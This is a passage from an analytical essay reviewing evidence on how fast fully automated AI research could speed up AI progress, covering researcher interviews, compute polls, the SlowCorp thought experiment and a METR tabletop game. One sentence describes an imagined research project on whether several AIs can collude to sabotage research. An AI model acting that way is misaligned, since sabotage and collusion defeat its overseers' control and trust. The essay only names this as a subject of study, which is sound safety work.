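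This doesn't rule out a speedup of 20, but most of the progress would have to come from somewhere other than full training runs. Chan and colleagues suggest that the company could keep improving the same model with further training after the main run, or find ways to train models in less time. But they say it is unclear how far either could go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress.

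Several interviewees pointed to work that needs little compute. One thought that AI workers could find much better prompts and scaffolding, which would be especially useful in research and software engineering. The same person said that fine-tuning uses only a small fraction of companies' compute and is limited more by a shortage of people than by a shortage of chips. An AI workforce could therefore produce many more specialised models. The overall speedup depends on how much of AI progress can come from improvements like these, which is unclear from the interviews.

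A larger set of interviews found less agreement on compute. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5. But the interviewers mostly asked what might prevent AI from automating research, whereas Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson told people to assume that it already had. Someone could easily think that a company will have enough compute to build automated researchers but not enough to make good use of them, so the newer interviews don't give much reason to doubt the older ones on this point.

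### Getting more from the same compute

The researchers disagreed far more about whether an AI workforce could make better use of its compute. The next table gives their answers for the four items on the interviewers' list, with percentages converted into speedups. Most of the figures cover only the experimental part of a project, but the last column covers the whole project.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better division of chips and staff |
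|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 | Less than for no bugs | More than for no bugs | About the same as for no bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100, very uncertain |
| 4 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "massively speeds things up" | Little effect |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland report that multiplying each researcher's separate speedups typically gives a much larger number than the researcher's direct answer. The geometric mean is 14 for the products and 5 for the direct answers. Researcher 5 is an exception, with four answers that multiply to only about 1.5 even though they expected overall progress to be at least 3 times faster. They must have been counting on something else, perhaps faster coding.

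Some of the disagreement about bugs may come from what people count as one, which the researchers said it was important to make clear. A typing error that crashes a program is a bug, but the term could also include misunderstanding a question and spending a week on an experiment before realising from the results that the question was misguided. One interviewee thought that avoiding subtle mistakes like these would make a big difference. Removing coding errors alone would help most in areas such as reinforcement learning, where models learn by trial and error and researchers' code tends to have more bugs. It would save less time on the largest experiments, because companies usually find the errors in smaller versions first.

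**Choosing and designing experiments.** One researcher thought that many humans are already good at choosing experiments, and that there was a limit to how good anyone could get because results are noisy and past experiments are only a limited guide to what to try next. Others saw far more room for improvement, because AI workers could read the entire research literature, which no human can do, and might quickly share ideas across the whole field. Another researcher suspected that a few experiments are worth vastly more than the rest, and that the AI workforce might run more of those.

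The last argument depends on the AI workers recognising a valuable experiment before running it. In the scenario they have the same abilities as existing staff, so any improvement has to come from more time to think. If researchers can predict a result about as well after an hour of thought as after a month, 900 times the labour per decision won't help much, but it could help a great deal if the best researchers make better choices largely because they think for longer. The interviews contain opinions on both sides but no evidence that would settle the question.

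Writing the code for a small experiment usually takes longer than running it, so an AI workforce could easily run many more of them. Researcher 3 expected a tenfold speedup from moving experiments to smaller scales, while Researcher 1 expected only 5%.

Tests on small models can miss methods that work only in large ones. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that had tested it only on the smaller models might have rejected one of its most useful ideas. The same researcher thought people could partly avoid this by carefully choosing the smallest scale that would still be informative. Another interviewee expected AI workers to develop better intuitions than humans about what to try at large scale.

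This question was still open in September 2026. Chan and colleagues say that researchers may learn little from low-compute experiments about what works in ever larger models, but that they can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and might get better at it. Takeoff forecasts depend heavily on the answer, as Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting results showed.

**Organisation.** Researcher 3 thought dividing chips and staff better could make a project 10 to 100 times faster, while Researcher 4 thought it hardly mattered. Researcher 3's belief may explain why they expected overall progress to speed up more than a single project. The sceptical view in the interviews was that companies already work hard at prioritising and use their chips very efficiently, especially in large experiments.

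The optimistic view was that large companies waste effort in ways that AI workers could avoid. Teams pursue work of doubtful value because it suits them, and executives can't keep up with everything they need to know. An AI company could have far more managers, and copies of a single model might coordinate more easily than people do. But the researcher who suggested this also suspected that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments, which companies already manage to run despite these problems. Another warned that extra workers can slow a project down, because the work may be hard to divide and everyone has to review everyone else's code.

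### What the scenario leaves out

One interviewee thought AI was highly unlikely to resemble human researchers in everything except speed. It would probably be much better at some tasks and worse at others. In the study by Field and colleagues, 15 of the 25 participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, often expecting the first to be harder for AI. If they are right, AI will be far better than humans at coding by the time it matches them at choosing experiments. Thirty fast copies of an ordinary researcher would then be a poor description of the first fully automated company, and would probably understate its abilities.

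*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* avoids the problem by defining full automation by its effect. Automation is full when AI speeds up progress as much as 30 copies of every researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, would. This definition is convenient for modelling, but it doesn't help a company recognise when it has reached that point or help a respondent picture working there.

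The scenario also fixes how quickly compute grows. Several interviewees doubted that a company with so much labour would accept this limit. It could have some of its AI workers earn money to buy chips, or design better ones. One researcher suggested that it might become rich and powerful enough to buy chip companies. These steps would make progress faster than in the scenario, though probably not right away, since chip factories take years to build. So they should affect the answers for 10 and 30 years more than those for three.

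Other omissions could instead lead to overestimates of the speed-up. The interviewers admit some jobs might not be automated immediately, such as maintaining and expanding data centres or meeting investors and other outsiders. They also assume the company would devote its AI workers to improving AI, though it might use many of them for something else. Several interviewees said the answer would depend on what was happening outside the company, which the scenario hardly describes.

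The pace the researchers used for comparison has also changed. In March 2024 AI did little of the work at these companies, but Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. If this has already sped up research, a fully automated company would be less than 5 times faster than today's companies, even if the average answer in 2024 was right.

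Finally, one interviewee stressed that many uses of AI depend on data from the physical world. Robotics is short of such data, and researchers need experiments to check progress in areas such as protein folding or controlling a fusion reactor. If labour were 900 times more abundant, workers would spend most of their time waiting for results. The interviewee thought the best use of that labour might be to get physical feedback faster, perhaps by designing laboratories very different from those humans work in.

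People disagree about how much the need for real-world data would slow down AI research itself. Transformer reports that Arvind Narayanan, a professor at Princeton, expects it to be a major limit on speed, and that Ege Erdil, co-founder of a company that makes training data for automating software engineering, finds the concern persuasive. Davidson is less convinced, arguing that AI companies themselves produce the most relevant data for automating AI research, because it consists mainly of examples of how their own staff do research. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test changes to AI systems, whereas progress in biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback.

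Both views could be right if they concern different kinds of progress. An automated company might get better at coding and mathematics very quickly while its robots improved only slightly faster than before. The interviewers asked about "AI capabilities" in general, so a researcher thinking mainly of language models could give a much higher answer than one thinking of robots, even if they agreed on how fast each would improve.

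## Asking about one change at a time

The five researchers Forethought interviewed had to picture an entire automated company. Forecasters can instead ask about one change at a time, then extrapolate from each answer and multiply the results. Most researchers have waited for chips, and most know a colleague who is much better than average, so they should have more experience to draw on when answering these questions.

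### More or less compute

Asking researchers about having less compute is an indirect way of asking about working faster. Suppose a researcher starts to work ten times faster while her company's stock of chips stays the same. She then has a tenth as much compute for each hour she experiences. If researchers with a tenth of the compute make progress at 0.6 times their usual pace, each of her hours yields 0.6 of an ordinary hour's progress. She experiences ten of these hours per hour of clock time, so she makes progress 6 times as fast as before.

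For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland drew on two informal polls of machine learning researchers. The first, on Twitter, asked how much faster people's research would go with ten times the compute. Of 185 respondents, 25.6% expected to go less than 20% faster, 36.8% expected to go more than twice as fast, and 37.5% fell in between. The second poll reached six AI safety researchers on Slack. Their estimates for ten times the compute ran from 1.01 to "more than 1.5" times their current pace. For a tenth of the compute, their estimates ran from 0.2 times their current pace to 1, meaning no slowdown.

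The Slack medians were 1.18 for more compute and 0.6 for less. For a tenfold change, the elasticity is just the base-10 logarithm of the change in pace, ignoring the sign:

$$\log_{10} 1.18 \approx 0.07, \qquad -\log_{10} 0.6 \approx 0.22.$$

| Whose estimate | Change in compute | Median pace | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack poll | 10 times as much | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Slack poll | A tenth | 0.6 | 0.22 |
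| Twitter poll | 10 times as much | 1.2 to 2 | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, for frontier researchers | A tenth | 0.4 | 0.40 |

The last row is a judgement, not a poll result. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that the Slack group's work needed less compute than the Twitter group's, and that researchers at frontier companies might need more than either, so they lowered the Slack median from 0.6 to 0.4. They then extended the figure from a tenfold cut to a thirtyfold one, because the AI workers in their scenario are 30 times as fast as people. They report a result of 0.22 of the current pace, but the formula in their footnote, $0.4^{\log 30/\log 10}$, gives 0.26. Multiplying by 30 gives a speedup of 7.8 rather than their 7. This error changes the result much less than their adjustment does, since the unadjusted Slack median would have given a speedup of about 14.

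They were reluctant to extrapolate much further. AI workers don't sleep, so a 30-fold speed advantage might amount to a 60- or 100-fold one. Lifland would have raised the figure of 7 to about 10 for this reason. Kokotajlo kept it at 7, partly because respondents had only considered a tenfold change.

### Why losing chips seems to matter more than gaining them

If the elasticity were the same in both directions, people who slow to 0.6 of their pace with a tenth of the compute would speed up by a factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67, with ten times as much. The Slack group's median speedup was only 1.18.

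Part of this gap is probably real. One person can only plan and interpret so many experiments a week, so she soon runs out of good uses for extra chips. Losing chips means cancelling experiments that she had already decided were worth running. Economists often describe inputs like these with a formula that Forethought discusses in connection with compute bottlenecks. If $C$ and $L$ are compute and labour as multiples of today's amounts, the pace of progress is

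$$P = \left(\alpha C^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

When $\rho$ is below zero, the two inputs are complements, and even unlimited labour can't raise progress above a ceiling of $\alpha^{1/\rho}$. The values that reproduce both Slack medians are $\rho \approx -0.58$ and $\alpha \approx 0.12$. With these values, the ceiling is about 38 times today's pace.

That number is too sensitive to one person's answer to rely on. One respondent said that a tenth of the compute would leave theoretical research unaffected and halve the pace of empirical research, and Kokotajlo and Lifland counted these as two answers. Keeping only the empirical answer lowers the median to 0.5 and the ceiling to about 12, while keeping only the theoretical one raises them to 0.7 and about 400. The choice would lead a forecaster to opposite conclusions about whether compute limits a takeoff.

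The rest of the gap may exist because the question didn't specify how long the researcher would have to adapt. Someone who loses 90% of her chips tomorrow has to abandon a project designed around them, and someone who gets ten times as many chips tomorrow has no project that needs them. With a year to change direction, she would probably lose less from the cut and gain more from the increase, which would bring the two elasticities closer together.

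The Twitter poll also suggests that the gap isn't universal. Its median falls about two thirds of the way up the middle group, which Kokotajlo and Lifland's summary treats as 1.2 to 2 times as fast. (Their footnote labels the group "20-200% faster", which overlaps with the top group.) If the answers in that group were spread evenly on a log scale, the median was about 1.67, which gives an elasticity of 0.22. The Slack group's answers about *losing* compute gave the same elasticity. The two groups do different work, so the match may be a coincidence, but the two polls together show little sign of strong curvature.

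Both polls asked about the respondent's own research, but a forecast has to estimate the effect on a whole company. If only one researcher loses her chips, she can still build on her colleagues' results, which would arrive more slowly if everyone lost theirs. The company should therefore slow down more than the individual answers imply. This is another reason to go below 0.6, though we can't work out from it how far.

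Even a tenfold change in compute may be further from researchers' experience than it seems. At the growth rates Cunningham and colleagues cite, a frontier company's chips multiply about tenfold in two years, but its staff grows by a factor of 4 to 9, so chips per person rise by less than a factor of 3. A researcher who has been there for two years has seen the company's total compute grow about tenfold without ever having ten times as much for her own work.

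### Halving each input over a decade

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, included a similar question about the past. It asked respondents to estimate how much less AI progress there would have been if only half as much of some input had been available over the previous decade. The inputs were researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms.

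Respondents expected the largest loss from halving the fall in computing costs, and the smallest from halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress. But opinions on every input varied widely, and the answers were fairly similar across inputs. Grace and colleagues take this similarity as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of progress.

The ranking is less informative than it looks, because computing costs and researcher effort were halved in different ways. Respondents were asked to imagine that computing costs had fallen half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the cost of a calculation had really dropped by a factor of 100, they were to imagine a drop by a factor of 10, which would leave computing ten times as expensive as it actually became. Researcher effort was only cut in half. Someone who assumed an elasticity of 0.22 would expect progress to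 be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute, but only 14% slower with half of it. So compute could have ranked first simply because respondents were asked to imagine losing more of it.

The survey has other limitations. Grace and colleagues got far more answers of 0% or 100% than they expected, meaning that halving the input would have made no difference or wiped out all progress, and they suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question. The inputs also overlap, since funding pays for both researchers and chips. And the question was about AI progress as a whole, including the gains from larger training runs, which a software multiplier leaves out. The survey is evidence that researchers consider all five inputs important, but its results can't be used as an elasticity in a takeoff model.

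### Better colleagues

Besides being fast and numerous, the AI workers in AI 2027 are all as good as the best human researcher. To estimate the effect of this skill, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends between November 2024 and March 2025, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. They had guessed that it would go 4 times faster, and the median answer was 6.25 times.

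Respondents also estimated how much of the difference came from research taste alone, and the median answer was a factor of 3.25. If the factors multiply, everything else, mostly engineering skill, accounts for another factor of about 1.9. Researchers at these companies seem to think taste separates the best colleagues from average ones more than engineering skill does.

Researchers have some basis for making this comparison, because they have seen what the best person on their team and an ordinary colleague can each do with a month and a fixed budget. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite differences in pay as further evidence that the gap is large, although a company might also pay a star researcher for her reputation or for what she knows about a competitor's methods.

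The step from one person to a whole company is harder. The best researcher at a company often decides what dozens of other people work on, so her taste already shapes many experiments that she doesn't run. Staffing the whole company with people like her would then add less than her individual record suggests. It could even create problems if all of them want to set the direction and nobody wants to maintain the data pipeline.

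This affects how a forecaster should use the 6.25. Real companies employ a mixture of people, so the relevant gain is from the present mixture to all-best, not from all-median to all-best. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the present mixture is halfway between the two in ratio terms, which gives

$$\sqrt{6.25} = 2.5.$$

They offer no evidence for the halfway point. If the best people's influence already puts the company three quarters of the way there, the remaining gain is $6.25^{0.25} \approx 1.6$. If it puts the company only a quarter of the way there, the gain is about 4. A respondent could estimate the gain directly if the question compared the all-best company with her actual one. Her actual company would also be easier to picture than one where everyone is average.

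Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the survey question in two ways. In one place everyone at the company is "as good as the best", and in another the company has only copies of the best researcher. Copies share blind spots, so a company of copies should make slower progress than one with equally good but different people. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat the loss of diversity as a separate factor in their calculation, which is right only if their respondents were imagining different people.

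The same answers also have to support claims about AI that is better than any human. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one that exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median. If each gap corresponds to a factor of 3.25, two gaps correspond to $3.25^2$, or about 10. This assumes that improvements in taste keep having the same proportional effect beyond the range anyone has observed.

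The AI Futures team, which includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, later tested part of this assumption in a survey with 12 respondents. The team wanted to know whether each standard deviation a researcher rises in relative standing multiplies their taste by about the same amount near the top of the range as it does lower down. They compared the rate of increase from the 90th percentile to the top with the rate from the median to the top. A ratio of 1 means that the two rates are equal. The median ratio was 1.01 if the respondents had a population of 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind.

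Suppose returns are steady and the best of 1,000 researchers has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, the figure the team uses in its newer model. Then someone at the 90th percentile has about 1.7 times the median's taste, and the best researcher has about 2.2 times as much as that person. The team advised taking the survey with "a huge grain of salt", and the survey covers only the human range. The same pattern would imply that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median has 50 times better ideas, and one reader of the model doubted that anybody could know whether that is true. The model includes upper limits on taste, so its gains eventually fall below the pattern, but the survey can't show where those limits are.

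These small surveys have become more important since AI 2027 came out. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which replaced the original forecast, treats better research taste as the likely main driver of any runaway software progress. In that model, faster coding matters less as the company runs short of compute for experiments.

### Imagining a slower company

A forecaster can also ask researchers how much they would lose if they had far less labour than they do now, rather than how much they would gain from vastly more. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland make this comparison using three imaginary companies with the same total compute.

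| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier AI company | Like today's frontier companies after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
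| Chips per person | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI workers think 50 times as fast as people. They experience 50 years of work in one calendar year. From their point of view, chips run 50 times more slowly, so 10 million chips are equivalent to only 200,000. SlowCorp reverses the change, so its staff do a week's worth of thinking while NormalCorp's staff do a year's worth.

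Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp could match everything SlowCorp achieves in at most about a tenth of its year. The move from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so he thinks it should also speed up algorithmic progress at least tenfold, and his best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be much slower than today's companies, but AutomatedCorp to be barely faster, would have to explain the difference.

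The argument also works in reverse. Someone confident that full automation would only double the pace of research could conclude that SlowCorp would do about half as well as NormalCorp. The comparison is mainly a test of consistency. The 10 and the 20 are one person's guesses, not survey results.

### Whether gains and losses should match

Greenblatt and Lifland list several reasons why the two moves might not be equivalent. Adding workers helps less as a company grows, because they have to coordinate. To allow for this, they gave SlowCorp only 5 times fewer people than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp 50 times more. The changes have about the same effect if the returns to staff numbers fall from an exponent of 0.7 to one of 0.3:

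$$5^{0.7} \approx 3.1, \qquad 50^{0.3} \approx 3.2.$$

They concede that a week is awkwardly short for people, who need time to get started on anything. Fifty years may also be more than 50 times as useful as one, but they expect the cut to a week to have the larger effect, so they suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate. The changes in researcher quality are also unequal, because SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp gets many more people at a level that NormalCorp already has a few of. If a handful of excellent people produce most of the important ideas, SlowCorp loses more than AutomatedCorp gains.

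A more basic worry is that companies have already balanced their spending on chips and staff, in which case a large cut could hurt much more than an equally large increase would help. A farmer with the right amount of water for her land would lose most of her wheat if she had a hundredth as much, but would gain little from a hundred times more. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI research is so finely balanced. Compute for research has grown more than 10-million-fold since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that began the current era of AI, and more compute remained useful throughout. Companies also can't simply buy faster people, so there is no reason to think their staff already work as fast as would be useful.

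Their most general reply is to imagine an alien civilisation with as much compute as ours, whose researchers think 50 times more slowly and are only as good as our median ones. These aliens could run the same thought experiment and worry that faster thinking would hardly help them. If we believe that we do much better than SlowCorp, we know that they would be wrong. Unless we have specific evidence that the returns to labour run out around the human level, we should expect to be wrong in the same way if we share their worry.

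The compute polls provide a little evidence of this kind. Slowing researchers down tenfold gives them ten times the compute for each hour of their own work. By the Slack medians, their company would progress at $0.1 \times 1.18 = 0.118$ of its usual pace, or about 8.5 times more slowly. If the researchers were instead ten times faster, it would progress 6 times as fast. So even if we take the gap between the elasticities at face value, a tenfold slowdown and a tenfold speedup change the pace of progress by fairly similar factors. The factors differ more for larger changes. At a factor of 50, the formula with a ceiling of 38 makes the slow company 41 times slower and the fast one only 14 times faster. Someone who accepts that formula can reasonably reject the aliens' lesson, but the formula depends on so few answers that rejecting the lesson confidently would be hard to justify.

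### Strange ratios and slow training runs

Readers of the post raised more practical objections. One pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per person and no sensible way to use them. Its staff can't do an ordinary large training run, because those take longer than a week. AI companies developed their methods with a few thousand chips per researcher. If that ratio changes abruptly, much of the damage comes from using the wrong methods rather than from having too little labour. The growth in compute since AlexNet isn't a counterexample, because the field had years to adjust to it.

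On this view, the fairer comparison is with a SlowCorp in a world that had always been short of labour. Its engineers would have learned to spread a training run over so many chips that it finished in a day, and would have automated far more of the routine tuning. This SlowCorp would still progress more slowly than NormalCorp, but the objector had no idea how much more slowly, and so had no intuition to apply to AutomatedCorp.

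I think this objection weakens the estimate more than the argument behind it. The reasoning that matches gains to losses still holds, but a SlowCorp that had adapted might fall short by a factor of 4 rather than 10, which would weaken the case for a tenfold gain from automation.

AutomatedCorp would face the same problem at first, with one chip for each worker, but its staff have 50 years of working time to develop new methods.

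Another reader compared 500 million chips for a week with 200,000 chips for 50 years, and mostly noticed the limit on training speed. Using ten times as many chips usually doesn't make a training run ten times faster, because moving data between them takes too long. He proposed a different SlowCorp, which runs 200,000 chips for 50 years while its staff work one four-hour session a year. He expected it to get much more done than the original SlowCorp, but still far less than AutomatedCorp.

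The post had already told readers to ignore any advantage from having more time for long runs. Its main author replied to the objection by suggesting that the reader imagine SlowCorp's chips as 50 times faster than normal and AutomatedCorp's as 50 times slower. The reader agreed in principle but couldn't set the intuition aside. That is a weakness in a question meant for surveys, since respondents who can't ignore the training time will exaggerate SlowCorp's handicap. The version with yearly sessions requires less pretending. Researchers can picture setting up a year's worth of experiments in an afternoon, and can probably guess how many would go wrong with nobody there to fix them.

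The hardest objection to answer is about the size of experiments. One critic argued that progress depends on the number of experiments close to the scale of the largest models, and that this number hasn't grown much since AlexNet because the largest models grew along with the supply of chips. If so, the long record of extra compute being useful is little evidence of what happens when labour grows and the number of large experiments doesn't. Like the interviewee who gave the example of human feedback, he doubted that experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have led to later advances such as reasoning models or tool use.

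The post's main author replied that many old discoveries, such as the transformer, still work at far larger scales. AutomatedCorp could also choose to build smaller models, so that more of its experiments would be close to full size. He estimated that training with about 1,000 times less compute would set it back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress. At 20 times the normal pace, it would make that up in about ten weeks. But the 20-fold pace is in dispute, and at 3 times the normal pace, catching up would take well over a year.

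## Simulating future work and asking for conditional forecasts

Readers of the SlowCorp post found it hard to keep its strange conditions in mind while estimating. Having people act out the scenario is one way to avoid this problem. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried this with three colleagues in a two-hour tabletop exercise, a game in which players work through an imagined situation. He described it in *We spent 2 hours working in the future* (March 2026).

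### Two simulated days at METR

Kwa gave the players imaginary AIs with a time horizon of about 200 hours. An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. The best real models of February 2026 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and METR expected 200-hour models 12 to 18 months later. In the game, only METR had the 200-hour models. Everyone else still had February 2026 technology, and METR's job was still to evaluate that month's models.

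The AIs succeeded half the time on tidy tasks with easily checked results that would take a human 200 hours, and 80% of the time on those that would take 40. They worked twice as fast as the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6, and wrote as well as an entry-level METR employee if they had the relevant context. Kwa, as game master, decided how well they did on messier tasks.

A manager and two researchers played themselves, with the priorities they had at the time. After 15 minutes choosing goals, they played four half-day turns. In each turn, they held a five-minute progress meeting, then spent ten minutes simulating about five hours of work. They recorded what they and their agents were doing each hour in a shared spreadsheet. The afternoon turns also covered the night, when the agents kept working. A 35-minute discussion ended the session.

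Kwa watched the spreadsheet, asked players to explain their moves, and judged whether the agents would succeed, based on what he knew about how long similar tasks had taken METR's staff. In an earlier version, he had scored each task's messiness from 0 to 5, changed its effective length by a factor of two per point, and rolled for success. This was too cumbersome for three players with at least 16 actions each, so the players made quick guesses and checked them with him.

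### From time horizon to speedup

Most of the group estimated that they had worked 3 to 5 times as fast as they would have in February 2026, getting through one to two weeks of work in two days. Kwa turned the lower figure into a rule of thumb. The imaginary AIs had about 17 times the time horizon of the real ones (200/12). If speedup is proportional to some power $k$ of the time horizon, then

$$17^{k} = 3, \qquad k = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 17} \approx 0.39.$$

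Each doubling of the time horizon would then make the work about 31% faster, since $2^{0.39} \approx 1.31$.

A single comparison can't show that the relationship is a power law. It could flatten out once people spend most of their time on tasks agents can't do, or steepen once agents no longer need checking. The exponent also depends on which estimate one uses. A speedup of 5, for example, gives 0.57. The difference grows quickly with extrapolation. For AIs with a 2,000-hour horizon, about a year of full-time work, the lower exponent implies a speedup of about 7 over February 2026 and the higher one more than 18.

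Like METR's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, the game gives a speedup over an earlier AI, not over no AI.

Kwa asked readers not to rely too heavily on the number. The players may have been too optimistic about how much they would have finished, and he expected the speedup to vary a lot between teams. He was more interested in what had slowed them down.

### What slowed the players down

The agents carried out ideas almost as soon as the players had them. A player could have a rough version of a design within a couple of hours and revise it, instead of thinking about it for days. Players then spent all their time understanding the results if the task was well within the agents' abilities, or checking the work if it was near the limit of those abilities. One player, Nate Rush, began by prompting agents to improve METR's system for collecting data from human participants. On the second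 day he was fully occupied trying to understand what his two colleagues' agents had built.

When execution takes so little effort, a researcher might as well try their best three ideas at once instead of only the best one. They then have to keep track of all three, and Kwa expected projects to become much harder to manage even with AI-written dashboards. Overnight, the agents could do perhaps 200 human hours of work, but only on tasks that suited them very well, such as improving a well-defined score. To use that capacity, the players had to arrange their projects so that such a task was ready every evening.

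The other delays came from waiting for experiments, data from human participants, and feedback from colleagues and outsiders. Kwa illustrated them with the timeline of an imaginary future project, a paper on whether several AIs can work together to sabotage research. The project takes about 42 days, but agents work for only about 8 hours, not counting the time spent running the evaluations. They write the evaluation code and set up the infrastructure in 3 hours, a job that Kwa thought would have taken over two weeks in 2024. METR then waits 10 days for access to an unreleased model. The project ends with 5 days of internal review, 14 days of review by an AI company and another 3 days of internal review, which together take up more than half of the schedule.

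Adding two weeks of coding back into this schedule would lengthen it to about 56 days, so nearly eliminating that step makes the project only about 1.3 times faster. This is hard to compare with the players' estimate of 3 to 5, because the timeline uses 2024 as its baseline and agents would save time on other steps as well. The players also estimated how much work they got through rather than how long a project takes, and in two simulated days they never had to wait for a two-week review. A researcher with five projects under review at once can finish far more papers a year even if each one takes as long as before.

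Kwa did expect people to run more projects in parallel, up to the point where switching between them becomes too inefficient. That would help an organisation like METR a great deal. It would help less with research in which each project builds on the results of the last and so has to wait for them.

Researchers could avoid some of the waiting by guessing. Kwa suggested starting long experiments before knowing whether the project needs them. Tom Cunningham, another of the players, imagined every draft coming with an agent's predictions of his colleagues' comments, the benchmark results and the outcome of any survey he might run. He could use these predictions to revise the draft and send it out only when he would learn the most from the real responses. One reader doubted that AI would make such predictions well. Kwa guessed that an agent with access to everything a senior colleague had written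 could anticipate at least half of her feedback.

Predicting comments takes few resources, but running experiments that may turn out to be unnecessary uses computing power. At a frontier AI company, where the interviewees in Forethought's study expected experiments to be the main bottleneck, running them early to save time would take far more resources than predicting comments.

### What the game adds to an interview

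Forethought's interviewers also asked researchers to picture a project with an AI workforce, but a researcher could answer with a single number for eight months of work. METR's players had to say what they would do at ten in the morning and what they would leave running overnight, and they had to deal with each other's output. An interview with one person probably would not have revealed Rush's problem on the second day.

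The game master can stop players from assuming that the AI does everything well, but his judgement then becomes one of the main assumptions, especially for tasks with no clear test of success. Another reader raised this after using Claude Opus to run experiments with only high-level guidance. He often found that it had made very poor decisions that didn't show in the final output, and that he had lost much of the speedup by the time he was satisfied with the work. A real researcher has to spend time checking whether an agent succeeded, which Kwa could decide immediately.

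Cunningham had a related concern. He felt like the head of a university laboratory who spends the day reviewing other people's work and may have no time to follow a detailed argument, so the laboratory ends up producing superficial papers. He worried less about this with agents because he expected verification to take little effort. The reader's experience suggests that this won't be true of every kind of research.

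The players spent 40 minutes describing two days of research instead of doing it, and people describing work seldom think of problems like a bug that takes an afternoon to fix. This probably raises the estimate, and nothing in the exercise could correct for it. The speedup of 3 to 5 is still an opinion, though the players had thought about the details for two hours before giving it.

METR's work also differs from a frontier AI company's. METR tests models, so its staff don't compete with a large training run for chips, but they do wait for other companies to grant access and review drafts. In the game, those companies had no advanced AI. A fully automated company could have its AI workers review each other's results and would depend less on outsiders, but it would need far more compute for its experiments, so its speedup could be higher or lower than METR's.

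Kwa proposed a version of the game about AI research and development, which he thought could inform takeoff models. He also wanted to try AIs with a 50-hour horizon, closer to what METR would soon be using. Two players rated the game 9 out of 10 and one rated it 11, and he hoped to run it monthly with different teams. METR's *Notes*, where his account appeared, doesn't yet include a second round.

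### Starting from a test that AI might pass

Another way to make the future concrete is to describe something specific that AI can't yet do and ask what would follow if it could. Owen did this in the 2024 interviews that supplied the earlier description of the research loop. He showed the researchers two tasks from tests then under development, according to *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), the full account of those interviews. In one, an AI had to replace part of a language model with a more efficient variant called sparse attention, train the model a little further and measure its performance. In the other, it had to fix a timing error in code that runs on Nvidia's chips.

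Owen asked the researchers how their own work would change if AI could do tasks like these by itself. Five of the eight thought that an AI able to run well-defined experiments would significantly accelerate AI research, and six thought the same of one able to debug. One researcher had spent at least a month trying variants of sparse attention, and estimated that such an AI would automate 60% of their time. Another thought that debugging, broadly defined, made up about 70% of coding time. At the other extreme, a researcher expected the experiment-running AI to save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

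By Amdahl's law, automating 60% of someone's hours makes their work at most 2.5 times faster, because the other 40% remains. Saving three days of a 60-day project makes it only 1.05 times faster. Owen warns that estimates of working hours may be a poor guide to the overall effect, which could be much larger or smaller.

The two researchers who were most pessimistic about automation over the next five years also doubted that solving these tasks would speed up research much. They may have expected AI to improve about as quickly as the others did, but thought the improvement would be less useful. They thought research depended on harder, more open-ended work. One of them argued that writing new code yourself is part of understanding it, because you see every decision that could later explain a strange result. Four of the eight researchers pointed out that checking an unreliable AI's work might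 take as much time as the AI had saved.

One sceptic nonetheless thought AI could bring a sudden and much larger acceleration if it replaced researchers on some tasks than if it only helped researchers who stayed in charge. The sceptic expected such help to bring a gain of 20 to 50% at most, and called even that pretty optimistic. METR's players worked somewhere between these two cases, since agents did nearly all of the execution but people still chose and checked the work.

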